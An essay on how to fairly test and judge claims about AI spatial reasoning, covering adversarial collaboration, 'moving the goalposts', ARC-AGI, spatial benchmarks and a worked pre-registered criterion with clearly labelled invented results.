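A researcher working alone can follow all these steps and still choose a test that opponents consider irrelevant. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design the test together and each predict the result. For spatial reasoning, a sceptic and an enthusiast would look for questions that the sceptic expects a model to get wrong and the enthusiast expects it to get right. If they predicted the same score, the test wouldn't help settle their disagreement.

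In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations. Personal conflicts were generally minor, but the projects took more work at the start than ordinary collaborations. People willing to work with their opponents may be unusually easy to get on with, so other scholars might have more conflict.

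The best-known recent example is Cogitate, which tested two theories of consciousness. According to integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's capacity to influence itself, and the theory's supporters think the network is probably towards the back of the brain. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front, plays an especially important role.

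Supporters of two theories of consciousness, global neuronal workspace theory and integrated information theory, agreed with neutral researchers on the predictions to test, the conditions for passing and failing, and how to interpret the outcomes. The neutral researchers then ran the study, recording brain activity in three ways while 256 people viewed faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*. Two years later, Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *Nature*, in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

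| Question | Integrated information | Global workspace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where can researchers read what a person sees? | Best at the back, and adding the front doesn't help | The front also carries it | The type of image was readable in both, but its orientation was clearly readable only at the back |
| How long does the activity last? | As long as the image is visible | Brief bursts at the front when the image appears and disappears | Some lasting activity at the back, but not for orientation; at the front, a burst only when the image appeared |
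| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, for as long as the image is visible | The front and areas specialised for the image, briefly | The registered measure supported neither theory |

The most direct problem for integrated information theory was the lack of lasting synchronisation at the back of the brain, and for workspace theory it was the missing burst when the image disappeared. None of the 655 electrodes in the prefrontal cortex showed the pattern workspace theory predicted, although the same method detected it elsewhere in the brain.

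The advance agreement affected how Ferrante and colleagues reported the third prediction. After the registered measure of synchronisation supported neither theory, they tried a second measure, and its results in recordings from electrodes inside the brain fitted workspace theory. Without registration, they could have presented the second measure as the main result and put the first in a footnote. Instead, they labelled the second measure exploratory and kept the first one's failure in their assessment. They also reported departures from the plan, such as including three patients whose performance fell slightly short of the agreed standard.

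The agreement didn't settle which theory was right. Ferrante and colleagues declined to give an overall verdict and invited readers to weigh the evidence. Each side published its own interpretation alongside the results. In October 2026, *Beyond Cortical Signatures* looked back at the study and concluded that neither theory's central prediction had survived intact.

Both sides could keep their theories because the study tested where and when brain activity should occur, not the central idea of either theory. Ferrante and colleagues had pointed out that supporters could change their minds about the brain areas and keep the rest. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* raises this as a general objection to such projects, which take years and a lot of money, after which the theories can still be revised.

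This is a fair criticism of the hope that one study will eliminate a theory, but it understates what the study achieved. A workspace theorist who now says that no burst is needed when an image disappears is visibly changing a published prediction. Supporters of both theories have also continued to take part in tests, and prominent supporters of each co-wrote *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026), which describes planned experiments on monkeys and mice.

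Intrepid, another adversarial collaboration on consciousness, improved on Cogitate by choosing in advance a statistical scheme for weighing the results of its experiments, which *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* describes. Cogitate had ranked its predictions by importance but had no formal way to combine them. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* warns, however, that when every theory has to make a prediction about the same experiment, the researchers may end up testing something peripheral to all of them.

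Opponents in the dispute over spatial reasoning could easily agree on a test of compass directions that neither side cares much about, and the loser could then dismiss the result. To avoid this, each side could write down, next to each prediction, which of its public claims it will withdraw if the prediction fails. If a sceptic can't name one, the test is probably not about what the sceptic believes, and the two sides should look for a different test before running this one.

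## Judging a criterion that changed after the results came in

A dated record shows that somebody changed a criterion, but not whether they had a good reason. Suppose a model needs 172 correct answers out of 200 to pass, and gets 180. A sceptic then looks through the questions, finds that the answer to 120 of them is "left", and says the pass shouldn't count. The sceptic is right that the test was a poor one, but might never have looked through the questions if the model had scored 90.

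Moving the goalposts means changing a criterion after seeing the results in order to get a preferred verdict. Outsiders can't see motives, so they have to judge a change mainly by its effects.

### The AI effect

Complaints about moving goalposts in AI are much older than language models. A quip known as Tesler's theorem defines AI as whatever hasn't been done yet. Pamela McCorduck, who wrote a history of the field, described the AI effect as an "odd paradox" in which each problem that researchers solved stopped counting as evidence that machines could think.

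Chess is the usual example of a criterion that changed after a machine met it. People long regarded chess as a mark of intelligence, but when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, critics said it had relied on brute force. If the standard rises every time a machine meets it, no machine can ever pass, and we learn nothing about machines from the sceptic's verdict. Some people also suspect that sceptics want to keep a special role for humans.

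That may be true of some sceptics, but Deep Blue's critics had a point. Before 1997, it was reasonable to think that playing chess that well required abilities that would be useful elsewhere. Deep Blue could do very little except play chess, which was good evidence that world-class chess didn't require general intelligence. The critics had learned something about chess, whereas it would have been evasive to deny that Deep Blue played it well.

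### Why researchers revise their tests

The psychologist Steven Pinker defended changing tests in a debate about GPT-3, an early large language model. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis had published questions that GPT-3 got wrong, and the blogger Scott Alexander expected each larger model to avoid the previous one's blunders. Pinker replied that Marcus and Davis's argument didn't have to depend on those questions, because they were testing the hypothesis that human language works the way GPT-3 does. He thought it made no sense to choose a single benchmark for an empirical question once and for all, since scientists need more sensitive tests as they learn more and new theories compete. As further evidence against the hypothesis, he noted that GPT-3 had to train on about half a trillion words, while children speak quite well after three years.

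This is convincing for the question Pinker had in mind, whether people think as the model does, because equal scores can't settle that. He treated what machines can do as a separate, engineering question, and his argument does much less to defend a claim that models *can't* do something. If a critic says that no language model can work out where a friend across the table sees the cup, and a model then does so reliably, the claim is false. The critic can go on to study harder seating plans, but the original claim is still false.

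*Summits and Goalposts* (2026), an essay on when it is fair to raise the standard for AI, gives another reason to revise a criterion. When a machine comes close to a human ability, people notice requirements that they had always assumed. In the essay's example, a student in a seminar on friendship with chatbots had made friends online entirely through text, and realised they had always expected to meet these friends if one of them travelled near the other. A chatbot can't meet anyone in person, and the student hadn't thought of this as part of friendship until the comparison with chatbots.

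Something similar probably happens with spatial tests. Someone who asks about a friend sitting across the table may not think to ask about the other seats, because a person who can answer for one seat can usually answer for all of them. If a model succeeds only for the opposite seat, the test depended on that assumption.

The risk is that anyone can claim after a result that they had assumed something all along. The student's claim could at least be checked against how people treat each other, since the student would be hurt if a human friend came to town and didn't get in touch. A hidden requirement for spatial reasoning should also be one we already apply to people.

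*Summits and Goalposts* separates fair revisions from unfair ones using a distinction from the philosopher Imre Lakatos. He called a research programme progressive if its revisions lead to new predictions, and degenerating if they only accommodate awkward evidence. Astronomers who believed that everything circled the Earth kept adding small extra circles, called epicycles, to explain how the planets moved. The epicycles fitted the known data but, according to the essay, failed to predict anything new. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers proposed an unseen planet and calculated where it should be. Johann Galle pointed his telescope there and found Neptune.

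Suppose a model correctly answers questions about rooms with eight objects, and a sceptic isn't impressed. If the sceptic would say of any room that the model must have seen similar ones, that reply is degenerating. A progressive reply would make a prediction that someone could quickly test and prove wrong, such as that the model is adding up the steps in the order the sentences give them, so its accuracy will drop below 50% if you shuffle the sentences.

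### The ARC-AGI tests

*Summits and Goalposts* applies this distinction to the ARC-AGI tests. In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet proposed that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires skills, and published a set of puzzles to measure it. Two new versions have come out since.

| Version | What it adds | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | The original puzzles | About 5% | About 80% (o3, late 2024) |
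| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | Interpreting symbols and combining rules | Well below people | Near human level after about a year |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Exploring, modelling, setting goals and planning | 0.43% (GPT-5.5) | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

The essay appeared when the leading models still scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. It argued that a future ARC-AGI-4 wouldn't move the goalposts, because each version defines success in advance, whereas a degenerating research programme only adds reasons why AI still isn't intelligent.

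Later events mostly support this. ARC Prize, which runs the tests, admitted that Astra had contradicted its prediction about action efficiency. Its refusal in September to call Astra an artificial general intelligence (AGI) was consistent with what it had said when it launched ARC-AGI-3, that saturating the test wouldn't prove a system was an AGI. It explained that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, while the real world is more complex and open-ended. For the next generation of tests, it is considering open-ended innovation and AI that improves itself.

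But the comparison with Neptune is a little generous. Nobody knew where Neptune was until Galle looked. Benchmark designers can try a benchmark on current models before releasing it, so those models' low scores are hardly a prediction. They can only really predict how later models will do, and ARC Prize's prediction about efficiency was wrong. Lakatos wanted at least some of the new predictions to come true. The ARC-AGI series is admirably open and easy to test, but that isn't quite enough to make it progressive in his sense.

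A series in which each new test targets what models still fail at also needs a stopping rule, or its designers can always point to a remaining gap. ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human, which suggests one such rule. If the designers seriously try to find tasks that people learn more efficiently than models do, and can't find any, they should say the gap has closed.

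### What happened to the spatial tests

If sceptics about spatial reasoning regularly changed their criteria after models met them, the history of spatial tests should show it. A change to a test can fix a fault, extend the claim to something harder, or be used to deny a result that the old test had established. The table shows what happened to four tests.

| Test | What changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
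| StepGame | Researchers corrected faulty sentence templates | Fixed a fault |
| OmniSpatial | Its designers introduced harder kinds of question after models had passed 90% on earlier tests | Extended the claim |
| SnorkelSpatial | Snorkel AI archived it, with a top score of 99% | Left the result standing |
| Furniture Assembly Benchmark | Nothing, but the best score rose from 28% to 80% | Left the standard alone |

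StepGame builds its questions from templates, each meant to express one spatial relation. If a template expresses the wrong relation, a model that reads it correctly is marked wrong. These errors affect long chains most. If 3% of the sentences are wrong, about 26% of ten-step questions will contain an error (1 − 0.97¹⁰), so even a perfect reasoner's accuracy would fall as the chains got longer. The templates needed correcting, whichever side of the argument the correction helped. Researchers who correct a benchmark should also rerun older models on the corrected version, because otherwise nobody can tell how much of a later improvement came from the new templates.

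The questions in OmniSpatial were harder than those in earlier tests. They covered a mixture that included geometry, traffic and other people's viewpoints, and the best model at its release scored only 56%. Earlier scores above 90% still show that models could handle the simpler relations in the older tests. The 56% is about a broader claim, so the lower score doesn't imply that models had got worse or that somebody had rigged the comparison.

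Snorkel AI's *SnorkelSpatial* has 330 text-only questions about a square board with a few particles on it. Each question lists between 10 and 200 actions that move or rotate the board or the particles. A particle that crosses an edge of the board reappears on the opposite side. In a short sample question, particle P1 faces south on a board that faces north. The actions rotate a different particle, move P1 backwards, then rotate the whole board by 180 degrees, and the question asks which way P1 now faces. The first two actions don't change P1's direction, but particles turn with the board, so the answer is north.

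Of the 33 models on the leaderboard, 19 scored between 11.8% and 15.5%, the runner-up scored 84.85%, and GPT-5.4 scored 99%. Snorkel AI doesn't explain why it archived the test, but the leading models have little room left to improve on it. Retiring a test does no harm as long as its conclusion still stands. A harder test won't change the fact that GPT-5.4 can keep track of objects on this kind of board through a long series of moves.

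Someone who cited GPT-4.1's 14.55% score as evidence that language models lack spatial reasoning might later want to deny a new result by saying that a grid of numbered tiles was never a real test of it. If they are right about the grid, the 14.55% was never good evidence either, and they should withdraw their earlier argument along with the test.

Epoch AI's Furniture Assembly Benchmark needed no revision. According to DoNews' *GPT-6 Astra在宜家家具组装测试中达80%准确率* (2026), it uses 60 photographs of deliberately misassembled IKEA furniture, and a model has to find the mistake by comparing the photograph with the instructions. gen-ai.news' *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now tell you exactly where you screwed up* (2026) reports that the best model scored 28% in November 2025 and that Astra scored 80% in September 2026. If each model tried each photograph once, the Wilson intervals are about 19% to 41% and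 68% to 88%. The intervals are far apart, so the improvement is real even on such a small test.

Epoch also noted that Astra is too slow to guide somebody through an assembly in real time. DoNews gives its median time as about three minutes, still the fastest of the models. The delay matters to anyone who wants an assistant, but a sceptic who used it to argue that Astra hadn't really found the mistakes would be evading the result, since the test was never about speed.

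None of these four changes denied a result. Four tests are a small sample, but they suggest that the people who build spatial tests are less to blame for changing criteria to deny results than the people who argue about the scores.

### A sceptic who said in advance that success would not count

In a 2025 post, *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, Kaj Sotala described simple tasks that language models had failed and argued that current methods wouldn't lead to AGI without new breakthroughs. He also said that if future models succeeded at all of these tasks, it would be no evidence against his view.

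Two of his examples are spatial. In a story he was writing with Claude, a character left her jacket in a closet with an item in its pocket, but later in the scene Claude had her touch the item as if she were still wearing the jacket. The other is a sliding puzzle in which a piece can move up, down, left or right into an empty square, and the model has to find the smallest number of moves from the start to the target.

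| Row | Start | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Sun, Leaf, empty | Snake, Star, Flower |
| Middle | Bell, Snake, Star | empty, Sun, empty |
| Bottom | empty, Flower, empty | Leaf, empty, Bell |

The answer is 15. The Sun has to move at least two squares, the Leaf three, the Bell three, the Snake two, the Star two and the Flower three, so any solution needs at least 15 moves, and a solution with exactly 15 exists.

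Claude 3.7 made an illegal move, and pieces vanished and reappeared in its diagrams. DeepSeek R1, o3-mini, Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 each moved a piece diagonally at least once. GPT-4.5 gave a 30-move answer that it described as "carefully reasoned and optimized". But when Sotala first asked Claude how to solve such a puzzle in general, it described a suitable algorithm. He then gave it the puzzle, and it wrote a program that found the 15-move solution.

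Sotala discounted later success because developers could easily train a model on his examples once they had read about them. He was worried because everything the models had already learned hadn't been enough for tasks a child could do. He took this as a sign that they generalise poorly and would keep failing at other things nobody had trained them for.

Counting failure as strong evidence and success as none would normally be cheating. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a model generalises well. If it does, it will solve the puzzle 90% of the time, and if it doesn't, 30% of the time. A failure should lower your estimate to 12.5% (0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.7)), and a success should raise it to 75% (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3)). You expect success 60% of the time, so the average of your two possible new estimates, weighted by how likely each is, is 0.6 × 75% + 0.4 × 12.5% = 50%. This average must always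 equal your starting estimate, so if failure would lower your estimate, success must raise it.

If developers train on the published puzzle, a model that generalises badly will also solve it 90% of the time, so a success should leave your estimate at 50%. Sotala's position is therefore coherent, but only for models that could have learned from his examples.

Some of the models that solved the puzzle couldn't have learned how from Sotala's post. One person who replied to the post reported that o1 had found the answer by writing and running a search program. OpenAI had released o1 before Sotala wrote the post, which describes how the model kept losing at tic-tac-toe in the same way. o1's success should count as some evidence against his view, especially because he had complained that models have learned the right method but don't use it unless prompted. Gemini 2.5 Pro's attempt supported him,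 since it described the same kind of search, didn't carry it out, and gave the answer as 23.

Sotala did change his mind about one part of his argument. He had been about 70% confident that reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, wouldn't change the overall picture. While imagining how they might improve, in the discussion below the post, he realised that a model could learn to keep checking whether anything it had written was unrealistic or contradictory. He lowered his confidence to 30% at most and added a note to the post. He also said that his view would have shifted if larger models had started to generalise better again at the earlier rate.

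The main objection came from a researcher who had made similar predictions and seen models overcome his strongest examples within four months. He described the record of claims about what language models can't do as "strewn with an unusually large number of skulls". Sotala answered that his claim was different because he expected models to master any particular task once developers aimed at it, and still to show puzzling gaps elsewhere. He also thought one could tell the history the other way round, with each new model raising hopes of genuine reasoning and then disappointing them.

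This reply makes the claim very hard to refute. A model that gets 99% of simple tasks right will still fail ten out of every thousand, so people who collect failures will always have new ones to show. They could also keep collecting failures from humans, who fall for visual illusions and trick questions. "Models will continue to have puzzling gaps" is almost certainly true but uninformative. To be worth testing, the claim needs a predicted failure rate on tasks that weren't selected for past model failures.

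A testable version could compare familiar tasks with new ones:

1. After a model's release, people who don't work for its developer invent simple rules that are unlikely to be in its training data. In one puzzle, for example, the pieces might move only diagonally, and a piece that leaves the board on the right might come back on the left.
2. They write questions that require little mathematics, such as whether a move is legal or where the pieces are after six moves. For each, they write a matching question with ordinary rules.
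3. They draw the test questions at random before trying any of them on a model.
4. People and the model answer all the questions in the same format, with the same access to notes and code.
5. The researchers measure how far each group's accuracy drops from the ordinary rules to the new ones.

If Sotala is right, the model's accuracy will drop much further than people's. The two sides might agree that his claim passes if the whole confidence interval for the difference between the two drops is above 15 percentage points, and fails if the whole interval is below 5. If people go from 95% to 90% and the model from 98% to 70%, the model has dropped 23 points more, which would support him if the test were long enough.

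Steps 2 and 4 address problems that readers of the post raised. One reader doubted that an average person could prove a solution was the shortest. Sotala agreed, but pointed out that nobody needs mathematics to recognise an illegal move. Another reader solved the puzzle while writing only text, as a model has to, and kept losing track of the pieces. He reached the right answer but was only 80% sure of it.

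No test can guarantee that a task is new. The researcher who mentioned the skulls said he knew of no principled way to tell what counts as unfamiliar to a model that has absorbed so much human knowledge. He recommended randomised tests, and was building one in which models experiment to work out the rules of randomly generated systems.

### Declaring success on an easier test

Enthusiasts can change the criterion too, by counting a pass on an easier test than the one people had been discussing. On 29 July 2026, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* listed a system called Tycho with a score of 100% on the public demonstration games of ARC-AGI-3. Anybody can practise on these games, so a perfect score doesn't show how a system would do on games its developers haven't seen. The leaderboard labelled the result clearly, but somebody could still have used it to announce that AI had solved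 ARC-AGI-3. Five weeks later, Astra came close to a perfect score on the semi-private games, so the announcement would have turned out roughly right, but Tycho's result still wouldn't have justified it.

A claim of success is even harder to check when the test is unpublished, as with Astra's perfect score on one researcher's private spatial questions in September. Sceptics also use private tests. Sotala's post quotes several people whose personal questions no model had ever passed. One of them had written ten logic problems two years earlier and decided to "freak out" if language models ever solved them. DeepSeek's model solved two and o3-mini-high solved three. He deserves credit for deciding in advance, but he had never checked his belief that most smart readers of the forum would get all ten right.

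Sometimes the test is fine but reports of it exaggerate the success. The gen-ai.news headline says that Astra can tell you "exactly where you screwed up" your furniture, but with a score of 80%, it misses one mistake in five. If every photograph shows a mistake, as DoNews implies, the score also doesn't measure how often Astra would find fault with a correctly built shelf.

### Questions to ask about a revision

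These five questions help to separate a repair from an evasion:

1. What verdict does the old criterion give, and does the person still report it?
2. What fault does the change fix, and would that fault have mattered if the result had gone the other way?
3. If the claim has changed, does the person say so?
4. Do people have to meet the new standard as well?
5. What result that nobody knows yet would count against the revised claim?

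Marcus's response to Astra on the day of its release does well on most of them. He accepted its success on ARC-AGI, calling it great and impressive. He added that it wasn't proof of AGI despite the test's name. This didn't change the standard, because ARC Prize had said the same when it launched ARC-AGI-3. He then predicted "loads of problems" with open-ended real-world tasks, and better performance where answers are easy to verify.

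He does worse on the last two questions. He didn't say which tasks he meant, how many failures would amount to "loads", or how people would do on the same tasks. He can't claim much credit for Astra Pro's poor score on the altered rooms in October, because he hadn't named that kind of task and a good score there wouldn't have counted against him. He also took Astra's symbolic notes as a vindication of his long campaign for AI that uses symbolic models of the world. That is a reasonable reading, but it means he could have claimed support from either success or failure. His response would need a list of tasks and a specific number of failures before anybody could test it, though it wasn't an evasion.

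In the second case, the change helped the enthusiasts. ARC Prize's standard software lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. A new option, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests. Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard software, depending on the effort setting, and between 96.7% and 99.9% with the adapter.

There is a good case that the adapter fixes a fault. People playing the games remember their reasoning between moves, so a model that loses its reasoning is at a disadvantage that has little to do with its ability to learn new games. This would be true whatever Astra had scored without the adapter. ARC Prize also reports both sets of scores, says it will continue to, and explains that they measure different things. The standard scores compare all models under the same conditions, while the adapter scores show what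 a model can do with the features its developer built for it. ARC Prize doesn't say whether it decided to add the adapter before it saw Astra's standard scores.

The change therefore looks like a repair to the test, but it can become an evasion when other people repeat the result. OpenAI writes near the beginning of its announcement that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 99.9%. Anyone who repeats this without mentioning the adapter has replaced the old test with an easier one. ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard software, and Astra's best score with that software was 62.7%.

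## A complete criterion, written out and applied

It is much easier to tell whether somebody has moved the goalposts if they wrote down where the goalposts were. The criterion below is a complete example for one claim about one model:

*GPT-6 Astra, at maximum effort and without tools, has a general method for building, transforming and updating a layout described in English, on problems of up to ten steps.*

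A method counts as spatial if it works on a representation, not necessarily an image, that preserves the structure of the layout. Calculating with coordinates counts, whether the model writes them in its reasoning trace or keeps them in its internal activity.

Both sides need to accept this definition before the test, or they will argue about it afterwards. When models beat people at a task that psychologists had thought required mental pictures, McCarty and Morales had three possible explanations. The models might have reasoned purely in language, used language shaped by their training on images, or formed something like pictures. The verdict under this definition doesn't depend on which explanation is right.

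The claim makes no comparison with people, so the pass mark is a fixed level of accuracy.

### The questions

The three families of questions follow An and colleagues' three primitives. Building a layout has its own family because a model that gets the layout wrong will probably get everything after it wrong too. Huang and colleagues found that mistakes in building a layout carried over into later reasoning.

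Each family has 200 questions of three steps, 200 of six and 200 of ten. A step is a relation, turn or move that the answer depends on. Counting steps is stricter than counting sentences. An and colleagues' program places each new object relative to a randomly chosen earlier one, so answering a ten-sentence question may require only two of the sentences.

Every answer is one of the eight compass directions, and "south-east" covers any position that is both south and east. Each direction is correct 25 times per 200 questions, so guessing would score 12.5%. These are three-step examples from each family:

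**Build.** *The shed is 5 metres south of the bench. The well is 3 metres north of the gate. The bench is 2 metres east of the well. In which direction is the shed from the gate?*

With the gate at (0, 0), the well is at (0, 3), the bench is at (2, 3) and the shed is at (2, −2), so the answer is south-east. A model that ignored the distances and let "north" and "south" cancel out would answer "east".

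**Transform.** *On a square board, a key lies 4 centimetres north of a coin, and a ring lies 1 centimetre east of the coin. Somebody turns the board a quarter-turn clockwise, and everything on it turns too. In which direction is the key from the ring now?*

Before the turn, the key is 4 centimetres north and 1 centimetre west of the ring. A clockwise quarter-turn moves north to east and west to north, so the key ends up 4 centimetres east and 1 centimetre north of the ring, and the answer is north-east.

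**Update.** *A cat is 2 metres west of a stove, and a dog is 1 metre north of the cat. The cat walks 5 metres south. Then the dog walks 4 metres east. In which direction is the dog from the stove?*

If the stove is at (0, 0), the dog starts at (−2, 1) and finishes at (2, 1), which is north-east of the stove. The cat's walk doesn't affect the answer. A model that still places the dog 1 metre north of the cat after the cat has left will answer "south-east".

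A second program solves every question independently, as in *DecompSR*, and a person checks a sample for ambiguity, because two programs can share a mistaken reading. In one of An and colleagues' published examples, a point moves to (2, 3, 0), is reflected "across the z-axis" and then moves up by 1. Taken literally, this gives (−2, −3, 1), which isn't among the four options. The intended answer is presumably (2, 3, 1), which treats the reflection as reversing only the third coordinate.

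### Three controls

Every question also comes in three altered versions.

The first replaces the objects' names with invented ones, so the gate might become "the trennop". An invented word may already exist, though. Cohn and Blackwell (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason about the Region Connection Calculus?*, had ChatGPT make up eight words and discovered after the experiments that one of them, "fablon", was a kind of sticky-backed fabric. *QSTRBench* avoided this by keeping only words that differed by at least two letters from every word in an English dictionary.

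Cohn and Blackwell renamed the spatial relations, and all six models they tested did worse. This criterion renames only the objects. The models tested in *DecompSR* handled varied object names fairly well, though their accuracy fell substantially as the number of steps increased.

The second altered version changes one word so that the answer changes. If the shed is north of the bench, the shed is north-east of the gate. If the board turns anticlockwise, the key ends up south-west of the ring, and if the dog walks west, the dog ends up north-west of the stove. These questions have their own scores, so a model's correct answers to the originals can't offset errors from failing to account for the changed word.

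The third keeps the logical form but removes the spatial content. Players in a game have red and blue points. "North" becomes "more blue points" and "east" becomes "more red points", with "fewer" for the opposite directions. The build question then reads:

*Dee has 5 fewer blue points than Cal and the same number of red. Ben has 3 more blue points than Ann and the same number of red. Cal has 2 more red points than Ben and the same number of blue. How do Dee's points compare with Ann's?*

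Dee has more red points and fewer blue ones, which corresponds to south-east. Instead of a clockwise turn, the referee swaps each player's red and blue scores, then reverses the sign of the new blue score. The instructions in this version specify how the numbers change, whereas in the spatial version the model has to work out what a turn does.

*Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval* (Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) is a precedent for this control. It presented the same underlying planning structures in terms of rooms, social ties or connected objects. The subject matter significantly affected the scores, though less than the structure or the choice of model did. This is a good reason to include the control, but the models tested are now several generations old, so the result is a poor guide to how Astra will do.

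In the table, "high" means at least 172 of 200 correct at every length in a family, and "low" means 106 or fewer correct at one or more lengths.

| Layouts | Points | What the pattern suggests |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The model has a method that works for layouts, and the same method may work for other things |
| High | Low | Spatial content helps, perhaps because the model represents space well or because it has read more directions than scoring puzzles |
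| Low | High | The model can do the calculations but has trouble with directions, turns or moves |
| Low | Low | The model may have trouble combining relations of any kind |

The first pattern doesn't prove that the model wasn't reasoning spatially at all. Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, studied how people and models put things in order. One strategy is to compare positions in an ordering learned earlier, which is easier when the items are far apart. The other is to chain relations step by step, which is harder when they are far apart. In 15 of 18 language models, accuracy rose with distance for familiar orderings, such as countries by population, and fell with distance for new ones described in the prompt.

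A familiar ordering can therefore have a geometry inside a model even when it has nothing to do with space. *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (2026) reports something similar in small transformers, the type of network behind language models. They were trained only on comparisons between neighbouring items, but came to represent items as further apart the more distant they were in the ordering. Equal scores on layouts and points could mean that a model uses something like space to answer questions about points, or that it uses nothing like space for either. The points questions therefore affect how researchers describe a result, but not the verdict.

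### The verdict and its limits

Three families, three lengths and four versions make 36 cells of 200 questions each, or 7,200 questions in total. The verdict depends on the 27 cells with spatial content. With a pass mark of 80%, a fail mark of 60% and 95% Wilson intervals, the rules are:

- **Pass:** at least 172 correct answers in every spatial cell.
- **Fail:** 106 or fewer correct answers in any spatial cell.
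- **Undecided:** anything else.

The model gets one attempt at each question, in a new session. Refusals and unfinished answers count as wrong. Before registering the criterion, the researchers write programs that answer the questions using simple shortcuts, such as ignoring the distances. If any program scores above 40% in a spatial cell, they have to improve the questions before registering.

The pass rule is strict because the claim covers every cell. If the results in different cells are independent, a model with a true accuracy of 92% in every cell will pass about 96% of the time, but one with 90% will pass slightly less than half the time. When the second model doesn't pass, the result will nearly always be undecided, so bad luck is unlikely to count as a refutation.

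The researchers register the program and rules first, and generate the questions afterwards from a seed that nobody could have chosen. They can then make only three kinds of amendment:

1. They can replace a faulty question, in all four versions, with the next one from the program. Whoever decides that it is faulty must not have seen the model's answers.
2. They can repeat a request that failed for a technical reason, such as a lost connection.
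3. They can correct the software that reads the answers, if they apply the correction to every cell.

Any other change creates a new criterion, which needs new questions, and the researchers still have to report the old verdict.

The criterion expires on 31 December 2027, or earlier if OpenAI withdraws this version of Astra. Verdicts reached before it expires still stand, but anyone who wants to use the criterion later has to review and register it again. It needs an expiry date because models improve quickly. On *QSTRBench*, OpenAI's models went from 6% to 92% in about two years.

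A verdict on one version of a model may not hold for the next. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 both scored about 90% on *QSTRBench*, but GPT-5.1, released between them, scored 22%. GPT-5.1 wrote an average of 24 tokens per question, compared with 4,149 for GPT-5. The researchers should therefore record how much the model writes as well as its effort setting.

### What each side signs

Before the test, a sceptic and an enthusiast each sign one column of this table:

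| | Sceptic | Enthusiast |
|---|---|---|
| My prediction | At least one cell with invented names will have 106 or fewer correct answers | Every spatial cell will have at least 172 correct answers |
| The result that would change my mind | A pass | A fail |
| The claim I would withdraw | "Astra only matches word patterns when it answers questions about layouts" | "Astra has a general method for reasoning about described layouts" |
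| The objection I give up | "It was only calculating with coordinates" | "The invented names or the wording confused it" |
| What I could still argue | Astra may have no inner map, and may do badly with images | A later model may pass, or Astra may pass with tools |

They also agree that neither will cite an undecided result as support.

The numbers matter because it is easy to claim afterwards that a vague prediction came true. Pan and colleagues give a good example in their multilingual benchmark paper. They think limited working memory explains the low scores on viewpoint, and predict that a scratchpad will raise those scores from about 14% to between 35% and 50%, while scores on the simpler levels will change by no more than 5 points. If both sets of scores rose equally, they would have to look for another explanation.

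### Three invented results

The models and results below are invented. Each model takes Astra's place in the criterion. The table gives the number of correct answers in each model's worst cell for each version of the questions.

| Invented model | Original | Invented names | One word changed | Points | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 185 | 181 | 183 | 184 | Pass |
| Model B | 179 | 92 | 176 | 181 | Fail |
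| Model C | 169 | 166 | 163 | 164 | Undecided |

Model A's lowest spatial score is 181 of 200, or 90.5%, with a confidence interval of about 85.6% to 93.8%. The whole interval is above 80%, so Model A passes and the sceptic withdraws the claim about word patterns. The enthusiast can say that Model A has a general method for problems of this kind, up to ten steps. Model A did equally well with points, so the result doesn't justify calling the method specifically spatial. It also doesn't show that Model A reasons as people do or could find its way around a photographed room.

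Model B would have passed if nobody had renamed the objects. With invented names, its worst score is 46%, with an interval of about 39.2% to 52.9%. The whole interval is below 60%, so Model B fails and the enthusiast withdraws the claim of a general method.

The sceptic predicted this result, but it doesn't show that Model B relies on typical pairings. The program places objects at random, so knowing where stoves usually stand wouldn't help. Model B also responded to the changed words, and it did well with points, where the players have ordinary names. It may have trouble keeping track of unfamiliar words. That would be worth testing, but the claim would still fail, because a method that stops working when "gate" is replaced with "trennop" isn't general. Researchers can still report that Model B got at least 88% right in every spatial cell with familiar names.

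Model C did well on everything except the ten-step update questions, where it scored below 172 in all three spatial versions. Its lowest score, 163, gives an interval of about 75.5% to 86.3%, which includes the pass mark, so the verdict is undecided. Claiming that Model C passes "up to six steps" would mean choosing the limit after seeing where the model struggled. Making that claim honestly requires registering it and testing it with new questions.

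Asking more questions could also settle the original claim, but if Model C's true accuracy on one of these cells is 83%, that cell alone would need about 1,350 questions to have an 80% chance of passing. Model C was about as weak on the ten-step points questions, so its difficulty may be with long sequences of changes in general.

### Is this only arithmetic?

The strongest objection is that every question in this criterion requires only adding and swapping pairs of numbers, so a model could pass without understanding space. The points game seems to support this, because it has the same answers but no mention of space. An and colleagues had a similar worry about their own state-updating questions. They found that many failures were purely arithmetical and concluded that success partly reflected skill with numbers.

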